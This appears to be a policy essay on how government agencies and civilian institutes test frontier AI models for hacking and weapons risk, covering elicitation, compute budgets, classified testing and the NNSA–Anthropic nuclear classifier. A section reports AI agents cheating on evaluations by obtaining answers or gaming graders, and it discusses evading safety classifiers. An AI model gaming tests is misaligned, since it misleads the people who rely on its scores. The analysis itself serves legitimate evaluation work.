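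Agencies could also copy real networks. UK AISI concedes that Zero Energy is unlike most companies, and an agency that has studied power stations or telephone networks could build a test network that resembles them more closely. But the companies that run those networks know them at least as well and could help a civilian tester. Only the agencies could copy a rival government's network, and a test on that copy would mainly measure how useful the model was to American spies, not how much it would help someone attack the United States.

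Their greatest advantage is probably in comparing a model with the tools that attackers already have. Suppose a model gets into a certain kind of network 60% of the time. If a criminal gang succeeds 5% of the time with its usual tools, the uplift is 55 percentage points. If a foreign intelligence service already succeeds 55% of the time, the uplift is only 5 points. A commercial tester can estimate the gang's success rate from public cases, but estimating the intelligence service's rate requires knowledge of its tools. The code that CrySyS Lab studied suggests that the NSA has long collected that kind of information.

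As in the case of a state's nuclear programme, success rates also do not measure the time and staff that a model might save. UK AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so this question is also open for ordinary criminals, who can be studied without access to secrets.

A classified comparison would probably not change the rating of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI already puts at its highest level. It could matter more for decisions about who gets access and how soon. If the comparison showed that a model adds little to what hostile states can already do, developers might worry less about states and concentrate on keeping the model from criminals. They have little time to make such decisions, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the leading ones. The downloadable models trailed by 6 to 10 months on UK AISI's cyber tests in 2025, and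 by less on its later tests.

Secret tests also go out of date as fast as open ones. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the length of task that models can handle doubles in about the time it took to build Zero Energy. And a secret test is harder to correct. The institute disclosed a mistake that gave models an easier start on Zero Energy than it intended, so readers know about it. If a classified range had the same fault, a developer whose model failed the test might never find out.

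## Getting a model to show its full ability

A model's score depends partly on how the tester runs it, so a tester with realistic tasks and a flawless answer key can still misjudge what the model can do. A model may fail because the task is beyond it, or because it ran out of time, lacked software it needed or refused to try. Elicitation means removing the causes of failure other than lack of ability. It takes machine learning skill and a lot of computing power, which a security clearance doesn't provide.

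*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI tests, says that a claim about a model's ability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how the testers ran the model.

### How testers draw out ability

Testers usually start with the prompt. A model given one bare question and no tools often fails at a task it can do with better instructions. Testers can rewrite the instructions themselves or have the model read the record of its failed attempt and suggest changes.

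A model's performance also depends on the agent software, which lets it run commands, see the results and continue. Faults at this stage are often mundane. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), errors in using tools account for more than half of the failures in many agent tests. Researchers at Transluce raised performance on one hacking test by 10% by installing missing software packages. A weapons expert who saw only the final score could not have noticed the problem.

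Testers also choose how many attempts a model gets and how much computing it can use. They usually set the computing budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI measured the effects of both choices in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger budgets than published tests normally allow and let them submit up to 999 answers to each task. In half of the runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right.

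| Test | Subject | Gain from a larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. The budget made little difference on the two software tests partly because published tests already allow a lot of computing there.

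Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra submissions added 25.2 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 if it didn't. This is important for misuse because a hacker sees at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone with a plan for a biological weapon may not find out for months, if ever. A test that tells the model when it is right is therefore fairly realistic for hacking but too generous for biology.

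The largest published effect is in hacking. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest task, measured in hours of expert work, that leading models can complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer restricted any model that could do a full day's expert work, the token budget used in testing would determine whether the same model was restricted.

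The institute used the smaller budget for its earlier estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. No model finished the simulated corporate network The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no sign of a plateau on the institute's cyber ranges.

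More computing brings diminishing returns, though. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million:

number of doublings from 2 million to 50 million = log₂(25) ≈ 4.6

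gain per doubling = 25 points ÷ 4.6 ≈ 5.4 points

On that pattern, another 5 points or so would require 100 million tokens, at about twice the cost.

A determined attacker can also train a model further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this to its own downloadable model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in 2025, training it on hacking challenges and on tasks related to creating biological threats. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High level of risk in both fields. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of this result. For the extra training, OpenAI used what its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls its "field-leading training stack". An outside tester could download the same model but would probably have worse equipment. Outsiders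 can't train a closed model this way unless the developer allows it.

Safeguards can also hide a model's ability. If a model refuses a task, automatic marking will usually record a failure, so a test of the public version partly measures the developer's safeguards. ExecutiveGov reported in May 2026 that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing both versions is best, because the difference between their results shows how much depends on the safeguards working.

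### How hard to try

Attackers can get more out of a model than a basic test shows, using little computing power. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested repeated attempts, longer runs, better prompts, further training and redesigned agent software on a freely downloadable model. With the equivalent of eight hours on one advanced chip, they could raise its success rate on a set of hacking puzzles for high school students by more than 40% relative to the starting point. They also compared seven earlier evaluations, including tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American institutes, and found that none had improved the prompts, the model or the agent software in this way. Repeated attempts may help less on a live network, where a few failed logins can lock an account.

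How hard testers should try depends on the threat actor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that elicitation effort should match the resources of the attackers the developer has in mind. This doesn't justify a small token budget for tests that model lone amateurs, because nearly any attacker could afford a run at UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, which cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

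Amateurs' lack of skill is a better reason to expect them to get less out of a model. Many participants in the Active Site trial never showed the models a picture, which a professional tester would surely have done. Better agent software may narrow this gap by doing for the user what a skilled tester does now.

### Tests that overstate ability

Testers can also overestimate a model's ability if it cheats. CAISI searched the records of its agent tests and found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model obtains the answer, and in grader gaming, it satisfies the grading software without doing the task. There were too many records for people to read, so CAISI used language models to search them, and people then checked each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

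Shortcuts can inflate test scores a great deal. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares scores with and without a shortcut in five cases. The increase ranged from 0.447 to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the case with the smallest increase, models could look up the source of a science question, and about 70% of hand-labelled runs had used it. The researchers chose cases with a confirmed shortcut, so scores on most tests are probably inflated less.

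Ordinary marking mistakes can overstate or understate a model's ability. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that one popular test gave full marks to agents that listed every possible answer, which overstated performance by 40%. It also reports that the marking software for part of another test stopped recognising correct work because websites had changed since the test's release, which understated a model's performance by 28%. A scoring bug at METR made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was.

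According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most tests of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case, and current tests can't rule out that a model has a given harmful ability. That is probably right for misuse, since testers have limited time and attackers can keep trying. But overstating a model's ability also does harm if it leads a developer to block legitimate researchers.

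Keeping a test secret helps prevent contamination, which is presumably one attraction of the platform that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, launched in July to grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But secrecy doesn't stop a model from fooling the grading software, and it leaves fewer people to notice when one does.

### Who has the skill and the machines

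Developers have the advantage in almost every respect except classified knowledge. They can train a model further, remove its safeguards and run it on as many chips as they are willing to spare. Everyone else needs the developer's permission to do these things, unless they can download the model.

| Tester | Staff and computing | Access to leading models | Published work on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
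| Developers | The most computing and the most specialists in their own models | Complete | A lot, but they choose what to release |
| UK AISI | Enough computing for large studies | Unreleased models, by agreement | Detailed studies and free software |
| CAISI | Far fewer people than the NSA | Unreleased models, often with weaker safeguards | Methods and some results |
| NSA | Tens of thousands of people at its headquarters, few of whom can be AI testers | By agreement, with interruptions | Little, since its model tests are secret |
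| Energy Department laboratories | Some of the world's fastest supercomputers | By agreement | Some, such as the Los Alamos trial |
| Independent evaluators | Usually small teams | Whatever developers allow, often for days | Many studies |

The study by McFadyen and colleagues shows some of what a civilian body can do. Six models each tried 398 tasks ten times, for a total of 23,880 runs. Anthropic also gave UK AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview to test. CAISI runs its tests on Inspect, a free program that UK AISI created, so at least some of the skill is easy to share. A reported order to CAISI to stop publishing, which prompted the letter from Senator Budd's office, would make sharing it harder.

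Every government agency that tests models has trouble matching industry pay. Most American federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year, while leading researchers at AI companies can earn millions. The Energy Department's laboratories have somewhat more freedom to set salaries, because contractors run most of them. Some people will take a large pay cut to work on national security or public safety, but an agency that relies on such people will struggle to keep enough of them.

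### The reported billions

In September 2026 a report put the NSA's spending on model testing in the billions of dollars. This is weak evidence about the size of the agency's testing effort, because the figure is unconfirmed and the NSA's budget is secret, so outsiders can't check the amount or find out what it would cover.

A better documented sum of that size is the $9 billion in a secret emergency request, which The Next Web described in May and the White House had approved. The money was for data centres and advanced chips that would let several spy agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, run AI models on top-secret networks. Those agencies want to use the models as well as test them, so testing would account for only part of the cost.

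The request is more useful as evidence of a chip shortage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a lack of chips had made it harder for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the newest models on classified networks. Ten days after that report, the president gave the NSA a central role in testing.

Running an ordinary hacking test costs very little compared with paying people to spend months building realistic targets. At $10 a run, giving a model five attempts at each of UK AISI's 71 challenges would cost about $3,550, and a hundred times as many runs would cost about $355,000. Secret tasks make good elicitation more expensive because an agency can't simply send them to the developer's usual computers. It may need a copy of the model on separate machines that meet the rules for secret material.

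### When parts of the NSA lost a model

In June 2026 parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two anonymous people familiar with the matter. One said some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose the model. The other thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The New York Times also reported the loss. By August the administration had lifted the restrictions, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The loss therefore seems well established, but its extent is unclear.

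The NSA lost access because the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic, which forced the company to pull back its newest models. An American official gave The Economist's defence editor a slightly different explanation, saying that the NSA's red teams had authority to use Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. Either way, the agency was using a tool it did not control, and a decision elsewhere in its own government was enough to interrupt the work.

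In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was among about 40 organisations with access to Mythos Preview. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through UK AISI, a civilian tester.

The NSA evidently wants a more secure position. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. He did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased one. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government system or testing classified networks with a model. A copy on the government's own machines would be the hardest for anyone else to switch off, but it would need the chips that the agencies lacked in May.

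### What the agencies bring

The NSA's supporters have a good argument that it could become an excellent tester. Defense One (2026) reported that Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, called it the place "where our real computational brains are". For decades the agency has employed mathematicians to break codes, and its staff are used to running very large computations in secret. Someone with that background could probably learn elicitation faster than most new recruits.

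VandeHei (2026) went further in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published in December, and called the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the strongest models. That claim is hard to accept as it stands, because CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations. VandeHei's figure of tens of thousands of workers covers all the military personnel, civilians and contractors at the NSA's compound in Maryland. Most of them must do other work, and the agency's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, can be only a small part of the total.

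The same article has a better example of how the NSA's experience helps. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Few organisations are better placed than the NSA to judge how serious that is, or which systems would be at risk. The agency's knowledge helped with that judgement, but the companies had already drawn out the ability themselves, making the discoveries with their own models before telling the government.

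The NSA can also test a model on real classified networks, which no company could do alone. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An American official later said that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an authorised exercise on internal networks. Even if Warner's account is wrong, such an exercise gives the agency evidence that outside testers can't get from a simulated network.

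Among the Energy Department's laboratories, Livermore has El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers ever built, which it uses for classified weapons work, and Argonne has trained language models for science. Their staff therefore know something about how models learn as well as how to use them. But they still can't retrain another developer's closed model without that developer's help, and closed models are the ones that most need testing before release.

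### Which is scarcer

In testing models for hacking ability, machine learning skill is scarcer than secret knowledge, and access to the models is even scarcer. UK AISI's estimate went from about 2 hours to about 14 when it changed the computing budget, and few secrets would be likely to change the estimate as much. An agency with perfect intelligence about foreign hackers but a small computing budget would probably do worse than a civilian tester with a large computing budget and no such intelligence.

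The same is broadly true of biological and chemical weapons when the threat actor is a novice. Assessors' skill must then include helping ordinary people get the most out of a model in a trial, and they also need laboratories and many participants. This is less clear for a state weapons programme. Good elicitation would show what the model can do for an expert, but assessors might need intelligence to know whether that help would solve a problem the programme has.

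Nuclear weapons design is the main exception. Any leading developer can get its model to give its best answer, but hardly anyone outside the weapons laboratories can reliably tell whether that answer is right. The laboratories still need elicitation, because experts who ask only once and see a wrong answer could judge a model safe when it would have succeeded on its tenth attempt.

A shortage of machine learning skill is also easier to fix with money than a shortage of Restricted Data. An agency that lacks the skill can hire contractors, use free software such as Inspect and ask developers for help, whereas a company can't buy Restricted Data. The agency does have to keep doing these things, because the methods change with each generation of models.

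## Passing secret knowledge to assessors who may not hold it

Where a test needs both a developer's control of its model and an agency's secrets, either the model has to go to the people with the secrets or some of what they know has to reach the people with the model. There are five main ways to do this. In order of how much leaves the agency, they are:

| Method | What the assessor gets | What the assessor loses | How a failure might show |
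|---|---|---|---|
| The agency tests the model in a secure facility and gives a verdict | A yes, a no or a "can't tell" | The tasks, the evidence and the size of the effect | Open tests or later events contradict the verdict |
| The agency marks the model against a secret answer key and returns scores | Numbers to compare across models | Which answers were wrong, and why | A weak model scores as well as a strong one |
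| Agency experts write a list of warning signs that outsiders may see | Something to build safeguards with | Whatever the experts thought too sensitive to list | False alarms, while missed cases mostly stay hidden |
| A cleared liaison, a person with a clearance who carries questions and findings between the two sides, advises the assessor | Advice on particular tests, and answers to some questions | The reasons behind the advice | The advice changes when the liaison does |
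| The assessor's own staff get clearances | The secret itself, as far as they need to know it | Anything they can't repeat to colleagues or readers | Staff with and without clearances disagree and can't discuss why |

### Verdicts and scores

A bare verdict is the safest option for the agency, but it is easy to garble. Senator Warner's statement that Mythos broke into classified systems may be an example. An anonymous official quoted in Finley's (2026) Associated Press story, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. A developer deciding what to restrict would want to know whether the model had exploited the vulnerabilities or only identified them, but the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

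Secret tests can also give wrong results because of simple technical faults, such as a missing software package that makes a capable model fail. The developer's engineers would be best able to spot such faults in the logs, but the logs contain the secret tasks. The agency could instead run a public test in the same facility. If a model scores 80% on that test at the company and 50% inside the facility, the fault is probably in the setup. This check would not show whether the secret tasks were the right ones.

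For nuclear weapons, the facility must also be allowed to hold Restricted Data. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for this data, built with Amazon Web Services, and described it as part of modernising its computing. Such a system could in principle hold both a model and the weapons data needed to mark its answers.

Scores are more useful to a developer than a verdict, but they reveal more. Suppose a company sends an agency 100 answers and learns that 60 are right. It changes one answer, sends the set again and gets 61. The company now knows the new answer is right, which is the marking problem again. The agency can prevent this by questioning the model directly, so the company never sees the questions, or by reporting only broad score bands. But a band from 40% to 60% would hide an improvement from 41% to 59%.

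The answer key may also contain mistakes. To check, a company could submit a deliberately weakened model alongside the real one without telling the agency which is which. If the two get similar scores, the test probably isn't measuring the ability it is meant to.

### NNSA's list of warning signs

The best documented case of sharing is NNSA's work with Anthropic, which began with the most closed method and moved to a more open one. NNSA started red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that ran until February 2025. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the models. Axios reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings because the testing was so sensitive, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories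 and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to work on safeguards. NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. They used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

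NNSA could not share classified information with Anthropic, which in turn could not share its users' conversations. Anthropic called this gap between an agency and a company, rather than the technical work, the hardest part of the project. The two tested the classifier on invented conversations instead. NNSA supplied some example prompts and Anthropic generated more from them, over 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

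This arrangement largely avoided the marking problem, because NNSA had to say whether a conversation was worrying but never whether an answer about weapons design was correct. The list still reveals some information, because a person who had it could try to keep a conversation just outside what it covers.

A list of warning signs also stays useful longer than an assessment of a particular model. NNSA's findings about Claude 3 Sonnet are of little use for judging the models of 2026, which are far more capable. The topics a would-be weapon maker asks about have probably changed much less.

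### What the test figures mean

In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and labelled the other 5.2% harmless. It raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, but later corrected this.

The figures also reveal something about the test conversations. As there were no false alarms, every wrong label was a missed weapons query. Wrong labels made up 3.8% of all the prompts, and missed queries made up 5.2% of the weapons queries, so:

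share of prompts that were weapons queries = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.99⁸⁰).

In real use, nearly everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose Claude has 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects, and ten are with people who want to make a weapon. The classifier would catch nine or ten of those. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, that would add about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 100 would be correct.

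Anthropic found false alarms when it began monitoring a share of real conversations, though it did not publish a rate. Events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons into the news, and the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught test prompts from its own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is mildly encouraging, but the red teamers wrote their prompts to be worrying, whereas someone with a real weapons project would try to sound innocent.

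Dangerous conversations that the classifier misses are much harder to notice than false alarms, because nobody has a reason to look at them. The preliminary test might not have revealed them either, because NNSA's knowledge shaped both the classifier and the test prompts. A danger that its experts left off the list was probably missing from the test as well.

The classifier flags conversations that look like attempts to develop a weapon. It doesn't measure uplift, or how much the model would help, so it could be excellent even if the model couldn't do any physics.

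Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and regards the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as security theatre. According to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. She is right that a good classifier is not evidence of a danger. But her argument assumes that a model can't work out a secret from public facts, as Livermore's physicists did in the 1960s. NNSA's red teamers may know whether Claude can. The public can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic did not disclose the relevant findings.

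The collaboration shows that an agency can turn classified experience into something people without clearances can use, and then check how they used it. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool, and Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. But the work was slow, and Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, 16 months after the red teaming began.

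The work also depended on good relations with the government. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). A week later, Salem (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the order might affect the nuclear work. Anthropic could keep using a list it already had, but an agency that stops working with a company can't test the company's next model or correct the list.

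### Liaisons and clearances

An assessor working from a list may still need to talk to someone about an unusual model or an unexpected result. The most detailed public plan for this is the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department. The Energy Department would lead both secret and open tests for nuclear and radiological threats, and would also carry out tests for chemical and biological threats. The Commerce Department would lead open tests for chemical, biological and cyber threats, among others. It would also negotiate with companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments, and put foreign governments and outside evaluators in touch with the Energy Department.

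Under the agreement, the Energy Department could brief Commerce staff who had clearances and a need to know on "classified outcomes and conclusions". Even a Commerce official with a clearance could therefore receive little more than the conclusions, without the evidence for them. Other clauses offered more, including red-teaming techniques and the use of classified cloud systems for testing. But the agreement is not legally binding, provides no money, and allows a department to leave with only 30 days' notice.

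A larger group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, started in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the civilian institute now called CAISI chairs it, and the first members included the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of the ten (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

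TRAINS members develop tests and carry out red-teaming exercises together. This could pass on some of the experience that specialists can't write down, because a civilian tester who works next to a weapons expert can see what the expert worries about and what they ignore. There is little public evidence of how well this works. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported in May 2026 that the taskforce would assess leading companies' models before release, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, but that the administration had not disclosed the details of its agreements with the companies.

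The civilian side also needs enough staff to use what the agencies offer. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By November 2026 it had lost staff, had no permanent director, and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

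A civilian assessor whose staff have clearances doesn't need a liaison. The cleared staff can read the evidence, question the people who collected it and notice that an important test task is missing. But they can't tell colleagues without clearances why they want to change a test. If two people in a team of ten have clearances, the other eight have to trust those two much as they would have trusted a liaison. Clearances also don't guarantee a good briefing, as Osterholm's complaint about the bird flu briefing suggests.

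### Using research centres that already have clearances

In October, Mingyan Liu proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that federally funded research centres run the government's secret hacking tests. Liu names four candidates, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four already have the secure buildings and technical staff.

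The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the June 2026 executive order write the secret benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns it to a centre, and the developer gives the centre access directly.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
4. The centre sends its sponsoring agency a classified report on its methods, its results and the model's limitations. For each standard, the report states that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined.
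5. The director of the NSA, who already controls the threshold for hacking ability, makes the final decision.

The "undetermined" option improves on a yes or a no because it stops weak evidence from looking like a firm result. The account of methods would let agency staff challenge a conclusion before they acted on it. Developers would gain less because the report is classified.

Liu argues that the centres would have no stake in the result, because their contracts restrict outside work and developers don't fund them. That makes them independent of the companies but not of the government, because the agencies responsible for carrying out the order sponsor all four centres. A centre could catch a marking mistake or a badly configured model. It would have less influence over whether the benchmark measured the right thing, because it would be applying a benchmark that the agencies had written.

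Liu takes as a model FedRAMP, a federal programme in which independent assessors check the security of cloud services and government officials then decide whether to accept the risk. The comparison works well for the division of labour, but an AI developer could not read the secret benchmark and prepare for it, as a cloud company can with the FedRAMP standards.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates the cost at roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The first-year figure is three to seven and a half times what CAISI receives. Another proposal, the Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a research centre for the Commerce Department. The centre would give the civilian side its own technical staff, but it would probably need years to build the facilities and obtain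 the clearances that Liu's candidates already have.

### Trusting a conclusion without the reasons

The main objection to every method short of full clearance is that assessors get conclusions without reasons. A liaison may be able to tell an assessor that a model is dangerous but not why. The assessor then has to trust the liaison, who may be relying on a source as bad as Curveball. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* extends this concern to the public with the question of who gets to find out what secret evaluations conclude.

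How serious this is depends on what the liaison wants the assessor to do. If the liaison suggests an extra test task, the assessor can run it and see what the model does. The assessor has to trust only the claim that the task matters, and loses a few days if that claim is wrong. The British cyber agency's help with Zero Energy was advice of this kind, and UK AISI could publish the results. Advice to withhold a model is more serious, because it can cost a company a great deal and gives the company nothing to check.

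Anthropic faced a similar situation in June 2026, under the export controls that cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5. The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards on hacking, but Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. More than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the administration to lift the controls. They said the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to the Associated Press.

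ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that the administration lifted the restrictions within three weeks. Officials may have had good evidence that they did not share, so this doesn't prove the controls were a mistake. It also isn't clear that the missing reasons were classified. But without a full description of the problem, the company could neither fix it nor show that it was minor.

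Assessors can test an agency's judgment before they rely on it, for example by asking its experts to sort ten plans that outsiders already understand from public experiments into workable and unworkable. Someone who guessed would get all ten right about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰), so a perfect score would be good evidence of skill. The score would be weaker evidence of skill on secret subjects, where the experts might know more than outsiders or might all have learned the same mistake.

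Agencies can also publish a summary of part of their reasoning. In 2005, the WMD Commission withheld the name of al-Qaeda's Agent X but explained at length how American analysts had come to believe a fabricator. A summary of a secret model test could describe the threat actor, the number of experts and how much they disagreed, the computing budget, and the model's score on a public test under the same conditions. None of this would help anyone build a weapon. An outside specialist could use it to judge whether the testers had tried hard enough, but not whether their answer key was right.

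A summary of a secret report can mislead if it leaves out the doubts. In 2002, US intelligence agencies published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons that omitted many of the caveats in the secret estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded two years later that this had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. Someone outside the agency that wrote the summary should compare it with the full report. Staff with security clearances at CAISI or a research centre could do this without publishing anything secret.

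The American government, however, is now releasing less. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform. The administration has also declined to release key documents about its testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some of the framework may be properly classified, but CAISI used to publish its findings, so secrecy rules alone probably don't explain why it stopped.

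## What governments have sent to classified testing

The officials who decide which tests to classify can usually see the secrets that outsiders argue about, so their choices are some evidence of how much those secrets add to an assessment. This evidence is indirect, because officials may also classify a test to hide its results or choose an agency for its staff.

### The 2024 memorandum

The most detailed official plan is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2024. Section 3.3 divides the testing of AI models by threat and level of secrecy.

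| Threat | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The civilian institute now called CAISI | NSA, within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Energy Department, within 120 days |
| Biological and chemical | The civilian institute | A plan within 210 days and a pilot project within 270 |

The civilian institute would run voluntary tests before a model's release. Biden excluded nuclear risk from these tests, so the Energy Department would lead even the unclassified nuclear testing. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was to build facilities for unclassified and classified tests, using Restricted Data and classified threat intelligence. NNSA would complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model and, where appropriate, test both the ordinary model and versions with extra training. Officials evidently thought that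 weapons data would be of limited use without good methods for drawing out a model's capabilities.

The Energy Department also had to advise the president each year on whether models needed changes to keep them from disclosing Restricted Data. Elsewhere in the 2024 memorandum, Biden told agencies to consider how AI affects their declassification decisions, because AI systems had already extracted information from redacted data.

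For hacking, Biden wanted both unclassified and classified tests, and called the classified ones "complementary". This fits the mildest claim about classified knowledge, which is that it improves an assessment that would be sound without it.

The plans for biology and chemistry were much more tentative. Agencies were to write a roadmap for future classified tests, and the Department of Homeland Security would help judge whether proposed tests were feasible. One concern was that others might mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. Most of the other measures listed in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) concern unclassified work, such as screening DNA orders and agreeing on standards for publishing biological models. Officials seem to have thought classified biological tests were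 worth exploring before they knew what the tests should include.

Other agencies had to send their results to the civilian institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute would normally be the one to tell a developer that a model was dangerous.

### What the agencies carried out

The unclassified work went ahead quickly. By the end of 2024, the American and British institutes had published results from joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. The tests covered biology and hacking, among other subjects, although the institutes had tested the Anthropic model before Biden signed the memorandum. In January 2025, the American institute published a second draft of its guidance on misuse, with new appendices on hacking and on chemical and biological risks.

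Much less is public about the classified part. NNSA was already testing Anthropic's models and continued. The NSA joined the TRAINS taskforce, but there is no public confirmation that it met its 120-day deadline. There is also no public sign that the agencies finished the biological and chemical roadmap or opened the pilot project, though they may have done both in secret. All these deadlines fell after Biden left office in January 2025, and on his first day back President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum.

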